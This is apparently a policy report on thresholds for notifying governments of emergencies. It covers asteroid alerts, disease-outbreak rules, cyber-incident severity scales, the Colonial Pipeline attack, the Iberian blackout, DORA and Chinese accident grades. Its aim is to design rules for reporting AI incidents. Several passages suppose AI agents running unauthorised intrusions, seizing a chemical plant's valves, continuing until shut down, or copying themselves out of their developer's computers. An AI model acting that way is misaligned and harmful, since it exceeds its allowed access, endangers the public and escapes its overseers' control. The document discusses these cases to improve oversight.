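Some specialists heard about the asteroid later than they should have. A radar at Goldstone in California might have determined its orbit almost immediately, but the asteroid moved out of range around 29 December, before the radar's operators knew it mattered. The warning network has since tested automatic alerts at level 1, far below the level at which NASA calls the White House.

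### Why the probability rose and then collapsed

Early observations of an asteroid fix its future position only roughly. Suppose they place it somewhere along a line 1.27 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely and Earth lying on the line. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent, even though the asteroid's course has not changed. If further observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero. Real calculations give more weight to some points than to others, but the probability changes in the same way.

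A sound forecast can therefore triple and still probably fall to zero later. A forecast of 1 per cent, for instance, might have a one-in-three chance of rising to 3 per cent and a two-in-three chance of falling to zero, which averages out at 1 per cent. In January, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits for NASA, simulated how the figure might change as more observations came in. He found a 70 per cent chance that it would rise above 1 per cent, so NASA's managers could prepare for the notification two weeks ahead.

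The notification was correct even though the asteroid will miss. If a hundred asteroids reach a 1 per cent chance of impact, about 99 should miss, and a rule that avoided all false alarms would delay notification until it was too late to do much. A team led by Brent Barbee, a NASA engineer, later found that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory launch in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in February 2027, before its next pass by Earth in 2028. The launch would have been less than a year after Fast's email, which Barbee thought was too soon for current technology.

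The response was in proportion to the risk. Observatories gave the asteroid more telescope time, and the planning group met on 5 February and put off recommending any mission until more data arrived. NASA declined to publish a map of where the asteroid might strike. The alarm did little harm compared with an impact, but one case can't show that 1 per cent is the best threshold. That depends on how much harm a needless alert does relative to a missed one. The harm from needless alerts may grow, because two new observatories should together find about ten times as many asteroids as today's telescopes, and most of the experts Borzych consulted expected more alerts as a result.

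### A probability and a second sensor

Astronomers can calculate a 1 per cent chance because the laws of motion are the same for every asteroid, and new observations soon show whether the estimate was right. NORAD's officers had no such formula, but they knew what a launch should look like and had seen thousands of harmless detections. Officials assessing an AI system that might contribute to mass casualties have neither a formula nor a long record of similar cases. Two competent officials could estimate the chance from the same incident at one in ten and one in ten thousand, with no new observation expected soon to resolve the disagreement. If a rule required a call at 1 per cent, whether the call was made would depend mainly on which official was on duty.

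A second sensor would be easier to arrange, at least for some incidents. If an AI agent gained control of a chemical plant's valves, the plant's control system would have a record separate from the AI company's logs, and a duty officer could ask for both. The officer would need to check that the records were separate, since the three command posts that agreed in November 1979 had all received the same false data. But if an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's computers, the developer's logs may be the only evidence, leaving outsiders nothing to check them against.

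## Disease outbreaks: four questions and a list of diseases

When a new disease appears, nobody knows at first how easily it spreads or what share of infected people will die. International rules on outbreaks therefore have officials check whether the disease is on a short list and, if it isn't, whether the event has certain features they can judge early, rather than having them forecast deaths.

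These rules are the International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers them. According to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025), 196 states are parties.

### How a country decides whether to notify

Annex 2 of the regulations contains a flowchart for national health officials. They first check whether the event involves smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. If it does, they must notify the WHO of even a single case, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs", as a WHO brief puts it.

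For any other event that might concern other countries, including one with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions, which WHO's *Reporting events* lists:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is it out of the ordinary, or did it come as a surprise?
- Is it reasonably likely to reach other countries?
- Are other governments reasonably likely to restrict travel or trade because of it?

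A country must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes. With fewer than two, the flowchart in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* leads to a box marked "Not notified at this stage", and officials must reassess when they learn more. Officials must always ask the four questions about some diseases that have caused epidemics before, such as cholera and Ebola.

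Eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers require notification. Deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A country may have to report an event that has not yet done serious harm if the event is unusual and could spread abroad. It does not have to report a deadly but familiar outbreak that is unlikely to cross a border or disrupt travel or trade. Even the question about seriousness covers potential harm, since the factors listed in the annex's guidance include infections among health workers.

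National officials have 48 hours to assess an event. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* then gives them 24 hours from the assessment to notify the WHO. A country that used both limits in full would notify the WHO three days after its national officials received the first report. Neither limit includes the time a report takes to get from a hospital to the national government.

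A country can notify the WHO of an event without claiming that it will become a disaster, because the WHO's Director-General decides later whether to declare an emergency.

### The amendments of 2024

Governments agreed amendments on 1 June 2024 that took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They created the "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest level of alert. It applies to a disease that has spread widely between countries, exceeded what their health systems can handle and caused substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The definition gives no number of cases or deaths.

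The new level does not affect when a country must first report an event. The UK Government accepted the amendments, and the always-notify list in its protocol still has the same four diseases.

The United States formally rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, New India Abroad (2025) reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and health secretary Robert Kennedy Jr. objected that the amendments could undermine the country's right to set its own health policy. Italy also rejected them, according to the news agency 9colonne. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, says "a few other countries" did the same, most of them concerned about sovereignty, and considers the rejections misguided. WHO (2024) gave states that had not accepted the earlier 2022 amendments until 19 March 2026 to object, with the new text taking effect that September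 for those that did not object.

Rejecting the amendments did not cancel the older duty to notify. But the United States has since withdrawn from the WHO, so it is uncertain how its officials would now handle a notifiable event.

### When the council's staff hear of an outbreak

The most detailed public American rules are in the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*, which the National Security Council's staff wrote in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The playbook sorts outbreaks into phases. The table gives the first three, with the main triggers for each.

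| Phase | What leads to it | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | No unusual outbreak | Agencies, through routine monitoring |
| Elevated threat | One human case of a high-consequence emerging disease anywhere, or a cluster of cases of a new pathogen | Interagency committees that the council's staff convene |
| Credible threat | Several confirmed human cases of a pathogen with pandemic potential anywhere, or one case imported into the United States | The same committees, with some decisions going to the deputies, the principals or the President |

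One patient in another country can therefore be enough to bring a disease to the attention of the council's staff. The playbook names the pathogens that should cause most concern, including new coronaviruses. A variant of H3N2 influenza that people catch from pigs counts as a new virus, but the staff exempted it from the reporting policy because it rarely passes from person to person. The exemption applies only while that remains true. It spares officials repeated calls about a virus they already understand.

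If a threat develops quickly, the council's staff can use the Biological Incident Notification and Assessment protocol to bring the agencies together. FEMA's *Examples of National-Level Notification Modalities* describes the protocol as a way to quickly reach a shared understanding of a potentially high-consequence event, but gives no threshold for using it.

FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (May 2023) has the lead agency begin co-ordinating with the council in the elevated and credible threat phases. For outbreaks of human disease, the lead agency is usually the health department. The head of ASPR, the department's preparedness arm, decides when several agencies need to work together. The annex lists more than a dozen factors to consider, such as a single case of a very uncommon disease, or similar illnesses appearing at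 once in places far apart, but gives no numbers for them. When local officials declare that an air sampler in the BioWatch network has detected a dangerous agent, a national conference call follows within two hours.

The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) defines a "nationally or internationally significant biological incident" by its present or potential ability to cause harm, overwhelm existing resources and threaten security. It makes the council responsible for establishing and exercising the notification protocol. The memorandum that President Biden signed with it, the White House's *Countering Biological Threats, Enhancing Pandemic Preparedness, and Achieving Global Health Security* (2022), puts the National Security Adviser in charge of biodefence policy. It requires agencies to brief the council's staff on their progress at least quarterly,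 but does not specify when they must report an outbreak.

None of these documents gives a number of cases or deaths at which someone must notify the council, or a deadline in hours for doing so. If such figures exist, the government has not published them.

It is also hard to establish how much of this system still operates. In June 2026 ASPR's *National Biodefense Strategy Goals*, on the health department's website, still presented the 2022 strategy and memorandum as current policy. The playbook's status is less clear, since it was an internal guide and no order required anyone to follow it. The people who would apply these documents have changed too. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* reports that the Trump administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, and cautions against treating a reorganisation as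 a loss of preparedness. But a workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) describes the White House's central co-ordinating function as stood down. In February 2026 a working group, whose report The Republic of Agora (2026) reposted, urged the President to create a senior biopreparedness office within the council.

The pandemic office's seat on the council is of little use for notification if the office has no staff to receive reports. Some interest in the subject remains. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported cuts to biodefence programmes, but also a series of White House briefings with OpenAI about biological risks.

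### COVID-19: the first three weeks

By 27 December 2019, a doctor in the Chinese city of Wuhan had reported several cases of an unusual pneumonia to her hospital, which told local health officials. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices about it, which leaked online. The commission made a public statement the next day. The table applies the four questions to what officials had disclosed on each date.

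| Date | What was known | Serious? | Unusual? | Could spread abroad? | Travel or trade limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 27 cases of unknown cause, seven severe, no deaths | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 January | 44 cases, 11 severe, no deaths | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| 11 January | A new coronavirus, and a first death | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
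| 13 January | A case in Thailand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| 20 January | Confirmed spread from person to person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On a natural reading, the event was notifiable on 31 December. Seven people were severely ill with a pneumonia that doctors could not identify, which is both serious and unusual. But an official who wanted to wait could have argued that 27 patients in a city of 11 million, none of whom had died, were not a serious public health problem, and that nobody had shown that the disease passed between people. Only one question would then have been answered yes, and there would have been no duty to notify. That argument became much harder on 11 January and impossible after the case in Thailand. Depending on who answered the questions, the same rule could have required a report on 31 December or almost two weeks later.

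The list of four diseases could have removed this discretion. On 30 December doctors in Wuhan circulated a laboratory report that identified the SARS virus in one patient. The identification was wrong, though the new virus was a close relative. If officials had provisionally accepted the report, that single case would have required notification.

On 3 January George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, told Robert Redfield, the head of its American counterpart, the CDC, the news by telephone. Redfield told the health secretary, Alex Azar, who had the National Security Council informed, according to American newspaper reports from that spring. This is the first publicly recorded notice to the council.

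The council therefore heard about the outbreak three days after Wuhan's announcement and eight days before China reported a death. A threshold of fifty deaths would have delayed the call until 26 January, when China's reported toll reached 56. By then the Chinese government had sealed off Wuhan.

The response after the call was slower. Azar first spoke to President Trump about the virus on 18 January, according to the same newspaper accounts, and the White House announced a task force on 29 January. The President declared a national emergency on 13 March. Early notice gave the council's staff time, but no rule required officials above them to use it.

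### Influenza in 2009: a false impression of severity

The 2009 influenza pandemic had a much clearer trigger for notification. On 15 April the CDC identified a new influenza virus in a sample from a child in California, and two days later found it in a second child who had had no contact with the first. The United States notified the WHO on 18 April. Both children recovered. American officials reported the virus because it was new in people, before they knew of any deaths.

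By 23 April Mexico City had recorded about 854 cases of pneumonia, 59 of them (7 per cent) fatal. The WHO declared an international emergency two days later, and in June it declared a pandemic.

The virus proved far milder than those figures suggested. In May the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser and colleagues estimated that about 23,000 people in Mexico had caught it by late April, most of whom were missing from official counts. They put the share who died at around 0.4 per cent. The council's playbook, written seven years later, gives figures of 0.01 and 0.04 per cent.

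### Why early death rates mislead

Early death rates for COVID-19 were also too high. The table sets the two diseases side by side.

| | COVID-19 | 2009 influenza |
|---|---|---|
| First figures | No deaths among 44 cases | 59 deaths among 854 pneumonia cases, or 7 per cent |
| Early estimates | 15 per cent of the first 41 hospital patients; 3.8 per cent of confirmed cases in China by 20 February | 0.4 per cent of cases in Mexico |
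| Later estimates | Roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent of all infections before vaccines, varying greatly with age | 0.01 to 0.04 per cent |
| Deaths worldwide | About 15 million in 2020 and 2021, including indirect deaths | Roughly 150,000 to 575,000 in the first year |

Early estimates of a disease's death rate are subject to two opposing errors. Doctors find the sickest patients first, so the early count leaves out most mild infections and makes the disease look deadlier than it is. But deaths lag cases by weeks, which makes the disease look milder while an outbreak is growing. In Mexico, the first error was much larger than the second. In Wuhan, the reported death rate was zero on 3 January, and three weeks later it was 15 per cent among the first hospital patients.

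Ranking the two outbreaks by their first reported deaths would have put them in the wrong order. COVID-19 had no recorded deaths when the council learned of it, while the influenza virus appeared to have killed dozens of people within days of its discovery.

Forecasts would not have solved the problem. The playbook estimates the possible deaths from a new influenza pandemic by multiplying the world's population by the share who might fall ill and the share of those who might die. Its estimates range from 700,000 to 1.4 billion deaths, almost entirely because the death rate is uncertain. Under a rule requiring notification above ten million expected deaths, the decision to notify would depend on which death rate an official chose. FEMA's annex warns that identifying a pathogen may take hours, but establishing its lethality may take months.

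### The case for ignoring the death toll

Delay is especially harmful with an infection because cases multiply. Suppose infections double every five days, one infected person in a hundred dies, and death comes twenty days after infection. Fifty deaths then mean that about 5,000 people had been infected twenty days earlier. Infections have since doubled four times, to about 80,000, so an official who waits for the fiftieth death faces an outbreak sixteen times as large as the one that caused those deaths.

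A list of diseases avoids the delay because a laboratory can identify a virus before anyone knows how many people it will kill. It also produces more reports of outbreaks that never become serious. People have repeatedly caught bird influenza without starting a pandemic, and each such case can trigger a report. The extra reports do little harm if they only make officials look more closely, and officials can exempt a virus that has become familiar, as the playbook did with H3N2. The 2009 report was worth making because the virus, though mild, killed more than 12,000 people in the United States.

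A list also fails when the disease is new. COVID-19 was not on the list, and for the first week nobody could identify the disease. The four questions covered new diseases, but they left more room for argument. The two methods work better together than alone. AI researchers have begun to copy the always-notify list, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) models part of its scheme on it.

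### Reporting is costly to the country that reports

A country that announces an outbreak may lose trade and visitors within days. In 2009 several governments banned pork from Mexico, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries began banning flights from the region within two days. The prospect of such bans gives governments a reason to delay reporting. The encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations* notes that seven major reviews of the West African Ebola epidemic attributed the slow response partly to poor compliance with the regulations.

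The fourth question makes the conflict worse. A high risk of travel or trade restrictions counts towards the duty to notify, so the events that would most damage a country's travel and trade if reported are also more likely to be notifiable. Removing deaths from the test does not solve this, because a government can delay a laboratory result, or decline to answer "yes", as easily as it can undercount the dead.

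Under the regulations, the WHO need not wait for the government to notify it. It may act on reports from other sources, such as news articles, doctors and online disease bulletins, and ask the country to verify them. The country must give an initial reply within 24 hours. This is how the WHO learned of COVID-19. On 31 December its office in China found the Wuhan commission's statement on a website, and its headquarters picked up a bulletin about the leaked notices. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and again on 2 January. The government replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow but well before it would have had to concede that the outbreak was international.

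Outside reports can make it harder for a government to stay silent about an outbreak, because it gains less by waiting once it knows the WHO has heard. But these reports depend on someone noticing or leaking the facts, and in early January 2020 Wuhan's police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease. The WHO can also ask a government to verify a report, but it can't guarantee a full answer. It had no power to send inspectors into Wuhan without permission, and Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

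A security council faces the same difficulty with an AI company, or with any other organisation that would be harmed by disclosing its own bad news. Employees, customers or outside researchers could report an incident that the company had kept to itself. But to turn such a report into usable information, an official would need the authority to demand an answer from the company by a deadline.

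## Cyber attacks and power failures: severity levels and the decision to convene

In the United States, a group chaired by the White House grades cyber attacks from 0 to 5. The National Security Council's staff can therefore learn of a serious attack before officials have agreed how severe it is. But the published rules don't set a grade at which someone must tell the President, and the grades are defined with words such as "likely" and "significant".

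### What counts as a significant cyber incident

President Obama set up this system in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises, or is about to jeopardise, computers, the information on them or the machinery they control. The incident is significant if it is "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

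This is a forecast-harm threshold. Officials may count several related incidents together when applying it. Neither definition requires a human attacker. An AI agent that broke into a hospital's network on its own would cause a cyber incident, and a faulty software update might too. A chatbot that helped someone grow a dangerous biological virus would not cause one, because no computer would be at risk.

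A separate severity scale sorts incidents into six levels. AMU Edge's *White House releases new Cyber Incident Severity Schema* summarises all of them, and CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) gives the official wording for the upper ones. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

| Level | Name | Expected effect on public safety, national security, the economy and other interests |
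|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of consequence |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Possible |
| 3 | High | A demonstrable effect is likely |
| 4 | Severe | A significant effect is likely |
| 5 | Emergency | An imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or "the lives of U.S. persons" |

CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft for public comment, classes incidents as significant from level 3 upwards. Some co-ordination between agencies can begin at level 2.

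The scale combines the size of the harm with its likelihood, which makes unlikely disasters hard to rate. Suppose analysts see a one-in-ten chance that intruders in a water company's network will poison a city's supply next month. Harm is possible but not likely, which points to level 2, even if the poison could kill thousands. If the intruders could act tonight, the same odds might amount to an imminent threat to life, which is level 5, the top level. Officials have to decide how soon "imminent" is, and level 5 doesn't specify how many lives must be at risk.

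The numbering could also cause confusion. The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Annexes* set these levels beside the federal scale for physical disasters, on which lower numbers mean greater severity. "Level 1" can therefore mean a trivial cyber incident or a disaster that exceeds what any level of government can handle.

### Who sets the grade

The Cyber Response Group co-ordinates policy on significant cyber incidents. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) names as its chair the President's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The provision for a successor matters because the White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018. More than a dozen departments and agencies send senior people, including the FBI, the CIA and the Treasury. The group receives regular updates on significant incidents and makes recommendations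 to the deputies' committee when it needs higher-level guidance.

Under CISA's 2024 draft, these agencies decide an incident's severity by consensus. If they can't agree, the decision goes to the "NSC", which could mean the council or only its staff. Disagreement about severity is therefore a written reason to escalate an attack, however severe it turns out to be. The rule is sensible for incidents that nobody understands yet, because experts are most likely to disagree about those.

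A second body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, runs the response. The FBI leads the investigation of the attackers, CISA helps victims protect and repair their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. The principals, the deputies or the Cyber Response Group can order one of these coordination groups to be formed, and any two agencies that take part in the Cyber Response Group can request one.

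The agencies must form a coordination group in one situation, when a significant cyber incident affects a company on a list kept by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The list identifies companies where a cyber incident could reasonably cause a regional or national catastrophe. It contains possible victims, whereas the disease rules list possible events. Officials must still judge that the incident is significant, but they don't have to predict that the attack will be catastrophic.

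Cyber attacks that cause no physical damage can also warrant a council meeting. Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack* describes how the three agencies formed a coordination group in December 2020, after hackers who reportedly worked for a Russian intelligence service had broken into government and private networks. Reuters had reported a National Security Council meeting about the hack four days earlier. The hackers were stealing information, and officials did not need a casualty estimate to consider the hack important.

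*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019) criticises PPD-41 for providing no standard way to rank incidents on the scale, and warns that improvised judgements will cause confusion just when officials need to act quickly. CISA does have a formula for the incidents reported to it. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, each category of information gets a score and a weight, and the weighted average, between 0 and 100, determines the priority level.

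A formula makes grading more consistent, but an average can hide the most alarming fact about an incident. With four equally weighted categories, an incident that scored 20 on three and 100 on the fourth would score only 40 overall. When an incident could cause mass casualties, one extreme finding, such as an intruder in control of a chemical plant's safety system, should be enough to prompt a call.

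### Whether the rules still stand

PPD-41 is probably still in force. Presidential directives survive a change of administration unless a later one supersedes them, according to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025) by the privacy group EPIC. By October 2025, President Trump had issued eight national security memoranda in his second term. None of the seven public ones replaced PPD-41, but the eighth was secret, so the public can't be certain.

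PPD-41 may not last much longer. In December 2025, Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that the White House planned to re-examine it. The administration's new cybersecurity strategy came out in March 2026 but left specific directives to a later plan, according to Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026). No published replacement is known.

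The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan appears to remain the official version, unless CISA has finished its update since August 2025. CISA took comments on a draft update until 14 February 2025, and in August its page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered the update only as a draft.

CISA has changed more than the documents have. By March 2026 it had lost at least a third of its staff, and Axios reported that its acting director had just moved to another job.

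### Grading the attack on Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of the company's computers. Staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 6:10, as the chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the Senate.

The table separates what officials could know that day from what they learned afterwards.

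| Question | On 7 May | Later |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the attackers get? | Into the office network, and possibly into the pipeline's controls | Investigators found no evidence that they reached the controls |
| How did they get in? | Unknown | Through an old remote-access account that needed only a password |
| Who were they? | Someone demanding money | DarkSide, a criminal group, as the FBI confirmed on 10 May |
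| How long would the pipeline be shut? | Unknown | It began to restart on 12 May |
| What did the public suffer? | Almost nothing yet | Thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because of panic buying |

The government has not published a grade for the attack, but the definitions supported any level from 3 to 5 on the first morning. Level 3 was the lowest reasonable grade, because a long shutdown of such a pipeline would hurt the economy. An official who expected the shutdown to last more than a few days could have chosen level 4. Level 5 was also defensible, because it covers an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, and this service had already stopped.

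Later evidence suggested that the attackers had not reached the pumps and valves, so a spill or an explosion had been less likely than Colonial's staff feared. But the fuel shortage became worse than it had looked on Friday. In hindsight, level 4 seems about right, although someone who cared mainly about physical safety might prefer level 3.

The exact grade mattered little, because any reasonable grade would have made the incident significant. Officials could tell this because they knew what the pipeline carried and that it had stopped. Aides briefed President Biden on Saturday morning, according to the White House, before anyone had publicly confirmed who the attackers were.

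The first step in the notification chain was again the weak point. Colonial called the FBI that day but did not call CISA, whose acting director told senators the next week that the FBI had brought his agency in. PPD-41 worked as intended, since it requires the first federal agency that learns of an incident to notify the others "rapidly". But it sets no deadline in hours and did not require Colonial to call anyone. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring infrastructure companies to report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours, but CISA had to write the detailed rule before the requirement took effect.

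### The Iberian blackout

Spain's National Security Council met during the power failure of 28 April 2025, while the cause was still unknown. At 12:33 p.m., the electricity grid collapsed across mainland Spain and Portugal. Spain had lost about 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, roughly 60 per cent of what the country was using. Trains stopped, traffic lights went dark and many people lost phone service.

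The Prime Minister, Pedro Sánchez, convened the council that afternoon. At about six o'clock he told the country that the government had no conclusive information about the cause and was ruling nothing out. The council met again the next morning, when nearly all customers had power again.

Even then the government could not say whether someone had attacked the grid. The grid operator announced on 29 April that it had found no sign of an intrusion, while a judge at Spain's National Court opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. The government published its explanation on 17 June, seven weeks after the blackout. Voltage had risen too high, power stations had disconnected one after another, and the grid had lacked enough working equipment to bring the voltage down. The investigators found no evidence of a cyber attack.

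The death toll also emerged later, when press reports attributed at least seven deaths in Spain to the blackout. Fumes from a generator killed three members of one family in Galicia, and other victims had relied on electric breathing equipment. By that count, the blackout would not have met a threshold of fifty deaths, although tens of millions of people lost power.

Spain's National Security Law of 2015 lets the Prime Minister decide when to convene the council and when to declare a "situation of interest for national security". The declaration depends on how serious the effects are and how large, urgent and wide-ranging the response must be. The law sets no numerical threshold for either decision. Sánchez convened the council without making the declaration, and the government used civil protection law to take charge of the emergency in regions that asked it to.

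Ministers will evidently meet because of the extent of a disruption alone. But a national blackout needs no notification rule, because every minister notices it at the same time. If someone stole the software needed to cause a blackout but had not yet used it, there would be no outage to alert ministers, and the council would find out only if someone reported the theft.

### Europe's numbers for financial companies

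The European Union's rules for banks, insurers and similar companies rely much more on numbers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to report major computer incidents to their financial supervisor. Gomez and colleagues list the main thresholds:

- more than 10 per cent of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected;
- a duration of more than 24 hours;
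- effects in at least two member states;
- a financial impact above €100,000.

Under the detailed rules, a reportable incident must affect a critical service and generally meet two thresholds, which can be these or others, such as those for reputation and lost data. An incident need not meet two thresholds if it involves a successful malicious break-in that could lead to data loss, so a bank may have to report an intruder before any client has noticed a problem.

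DORA also requires companies to add together smaller incidents that share a cause. Suppose a faulty program at a large bank causes three failures of a critical service in four months. Each failure affects a different 40,000 clients and costs the bank €40,000, so none meets either threshold. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, which meets both, and the bank must report them as one major incident. PPD-41 similarly covers a "group of related cyber incidents", but gives no test for whether incidents are related.

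A company must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit keeps a company from gaining much time by investigating slowly, but a company that first judges an incident minor and later reclassifies it as major has four hours from the reclassification.

These numbers work because a bank can count its clients and usually knows which services have failed. Some suit urgent decisions better than others, because a company can establish within minutes that two countries have lost a service but must wait a day to know that a failure has lasted 24 hours. Spain restored almost all of its electricity in less than nineteen hours, so a 24-hour rule would have missed the blackout.

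The levels are also far too low for a security council, whose ministers should not hear about every €100,000 loss at a bank. A government could copy the structure and raise the figures, but it would need evidence about which figures separate routine failures from national emergencies.

### When the attacker may be an AI system

By 2026 AI agents were carrying out intrusions that nobody had told them to, so officials may begin an investigation without knowing whether a person is behind an attack. They can still grade its severity. In the Colonial Pipeline case they needed to know what had stopped working, and in the Spanish blackout they didn't know whether there was an attacker at all. Who or what carried out the attack matters more for the response. PPD-41 puts the FBI in charge of investigating attackers partly because a foreign state may be involved, but the most useful evidence about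 an AI agent may be in its developer's logs.

The American scale relies partly on the attacker's intended consequences, which would be a poor guide when the attacker is an AI agent. A ransom note makes a criminal's purpose fairly clear, but even an agent's developer may not know why it broke into a network. Officials would do better to ask what the agent could do with its access, because an agent that can open a chemical plant's valves is dangerous whether or not it was trying to reach them.

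They would also need to ask whether the agent is still running. Criminals who want a ransom have some reason to stop once they are paid, but an agent might carry on, or start on another network, until someone shuts it down. Only its developer or the company hosting it may be able to do that.

PPD-41 treats a private company in a cyber incident mainly as a victim. Federal responders protect its sensitive information and generally let it decide when to tell other companies and the public. This is reasonable when ransomware hits a pipeline operator, but much less so when an AI company's own agent has broken into someone else's computers, because the victims may need to know at once.

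DORA's rule on shared causes is worth adapting, but a single company would rarely see enough to apply it. If the same agent entered ten hospitals and did little damage in each, every hospital could reasonably treat its own case as minor. The agency that receives reports would have to connect the cases, which it could do only if hospitals reported minor ones. Use of the same AI model would be too loose a test, because a popular model has millions of users and the test would link unrelated incidents. A shared account, set of instructions or method of attack would be stronger evidence of a common cause.

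PPD-41's list of critical companies is its most promising feature for dealing with mass-casualty risks. A government could use such a list to decide where unauthorised control of hazardous machinery should trigger notification, without having to identify the attacker first. This rule would cover the water company and the chemical plant, but it would miss an agent that copied itself out of its developer's computers. The copying would count as a cyber incident under PPD-41 because it would jeopardise confidential information. Whether it was "significant" would depend on what officials expected the copy to do next.

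## National disaster scales in China and Britain

China grades accidents by deaths, serious injuries and financial losses, so officials don't have to argue over words like "likely" and "significant". Britain's crisis manual sets no casualty thresholds, so officials must judge whether an emergency needs ministers' involvement.

### China's four grades of accident

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a regulation on reporting and investigating workplace accidents in 2007 (*生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例*). Under the regulation, an accident needs to meet only one of three measures to enter a grade.

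| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses | Reports must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under ¥10 million | The city |
| Larger | 3 to 9 | 10 to 49 | ¥10 million to under ¥50 million | The province |
| Major | 10 to 29 | 50 to 99 | ¥50 million to under ¥100 million | The State Council |
| Particularly serious | 30 or more | 100 or more | ¥100 million or more (about $14 million) | The State Council |

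The threshold for notifying the State Council is ten deaths, because accidents in the top two grades are reported to it. From thirty deaths, the State Council investigates instead of the province.

The regulation covers accidents in the course of business, except nuclear accidents, pollution and defence research. It would apply if an AI system swung a crane into a group of workers, but not if a chatbot helped someone make a dangerous virus at home.

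Staff at the scene must tell the head of the company at once. The head then has one hour to tell the county's safety regulators, and each level of government has two hours to report to the level above. Under these limits, a report can take up to seven hours to reach the national regulator, which must tell the State Council immediately.

A 2009 set of measures, *生产安全事故信息报告和处置办法*, shortens the reporting route. For any accident above the lowest grade, the company must also tell the provincial regulator within the first hour. For accidents in the top two grades, the provincial regulator then has an hour to telephone the national regulator, which has an hour to telephone the State Council's duty office. The State Council should therefore hear within three hours of the company's head learning of the accident.

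Changes in the toll affect an accident's grade only if they occur within 30 days of the accident, or within seven days for fires and road accidents. The company must report any change during that time, and a higher level of government can take over the investigation if the grade rises.

The 2009 measures also cover near misses. A company must report an accident that puts ten people at risk, leaves three trapped or missing, forces 500 to evacuate, or endangers a site such as a power station or chemical store. But regulators generally have to pass these reports only up to the city level.

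### AI in China's emergency plans

In February 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council replaced China's 2005 national emergency plan. The main text, in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, mentions AI security once, in a long list of things to monitor that also includes weather, earthquakes, infectious diseases and unusual movements in financial markets. Authorities are supposed to look for early signs of trouble and propose warnings.

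The plan's classes of emergency are natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public order such as terrorism. AI is not among them, so officials would have to classify an AI emergency by the harm it caused. The Party's cyberspace office would co-ordinate the response to a cyber attack, and the Ministry of Public Security would co-ordinate the response to terrorism.

Another rule in the plan, which matters more for AI, requires officials to immediately report any event that could develop into one of the top two grades, whatever its current grade. If a collapse traps forty miners and rescuers have found no bodies, the death count alone would put the accident in the lowest grade, but officials would still have to report it immediately. The plan therefore sets a threshold for forecast harm as well as harm already counted, but it does not state how likely the worse outcome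 must be.

China's government could add grades for AI incidents without a new law, because the revised emergency law, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (National People's Congress Standing Committee, 2024), leaves the grading standards to the State Council or a department it chooses.

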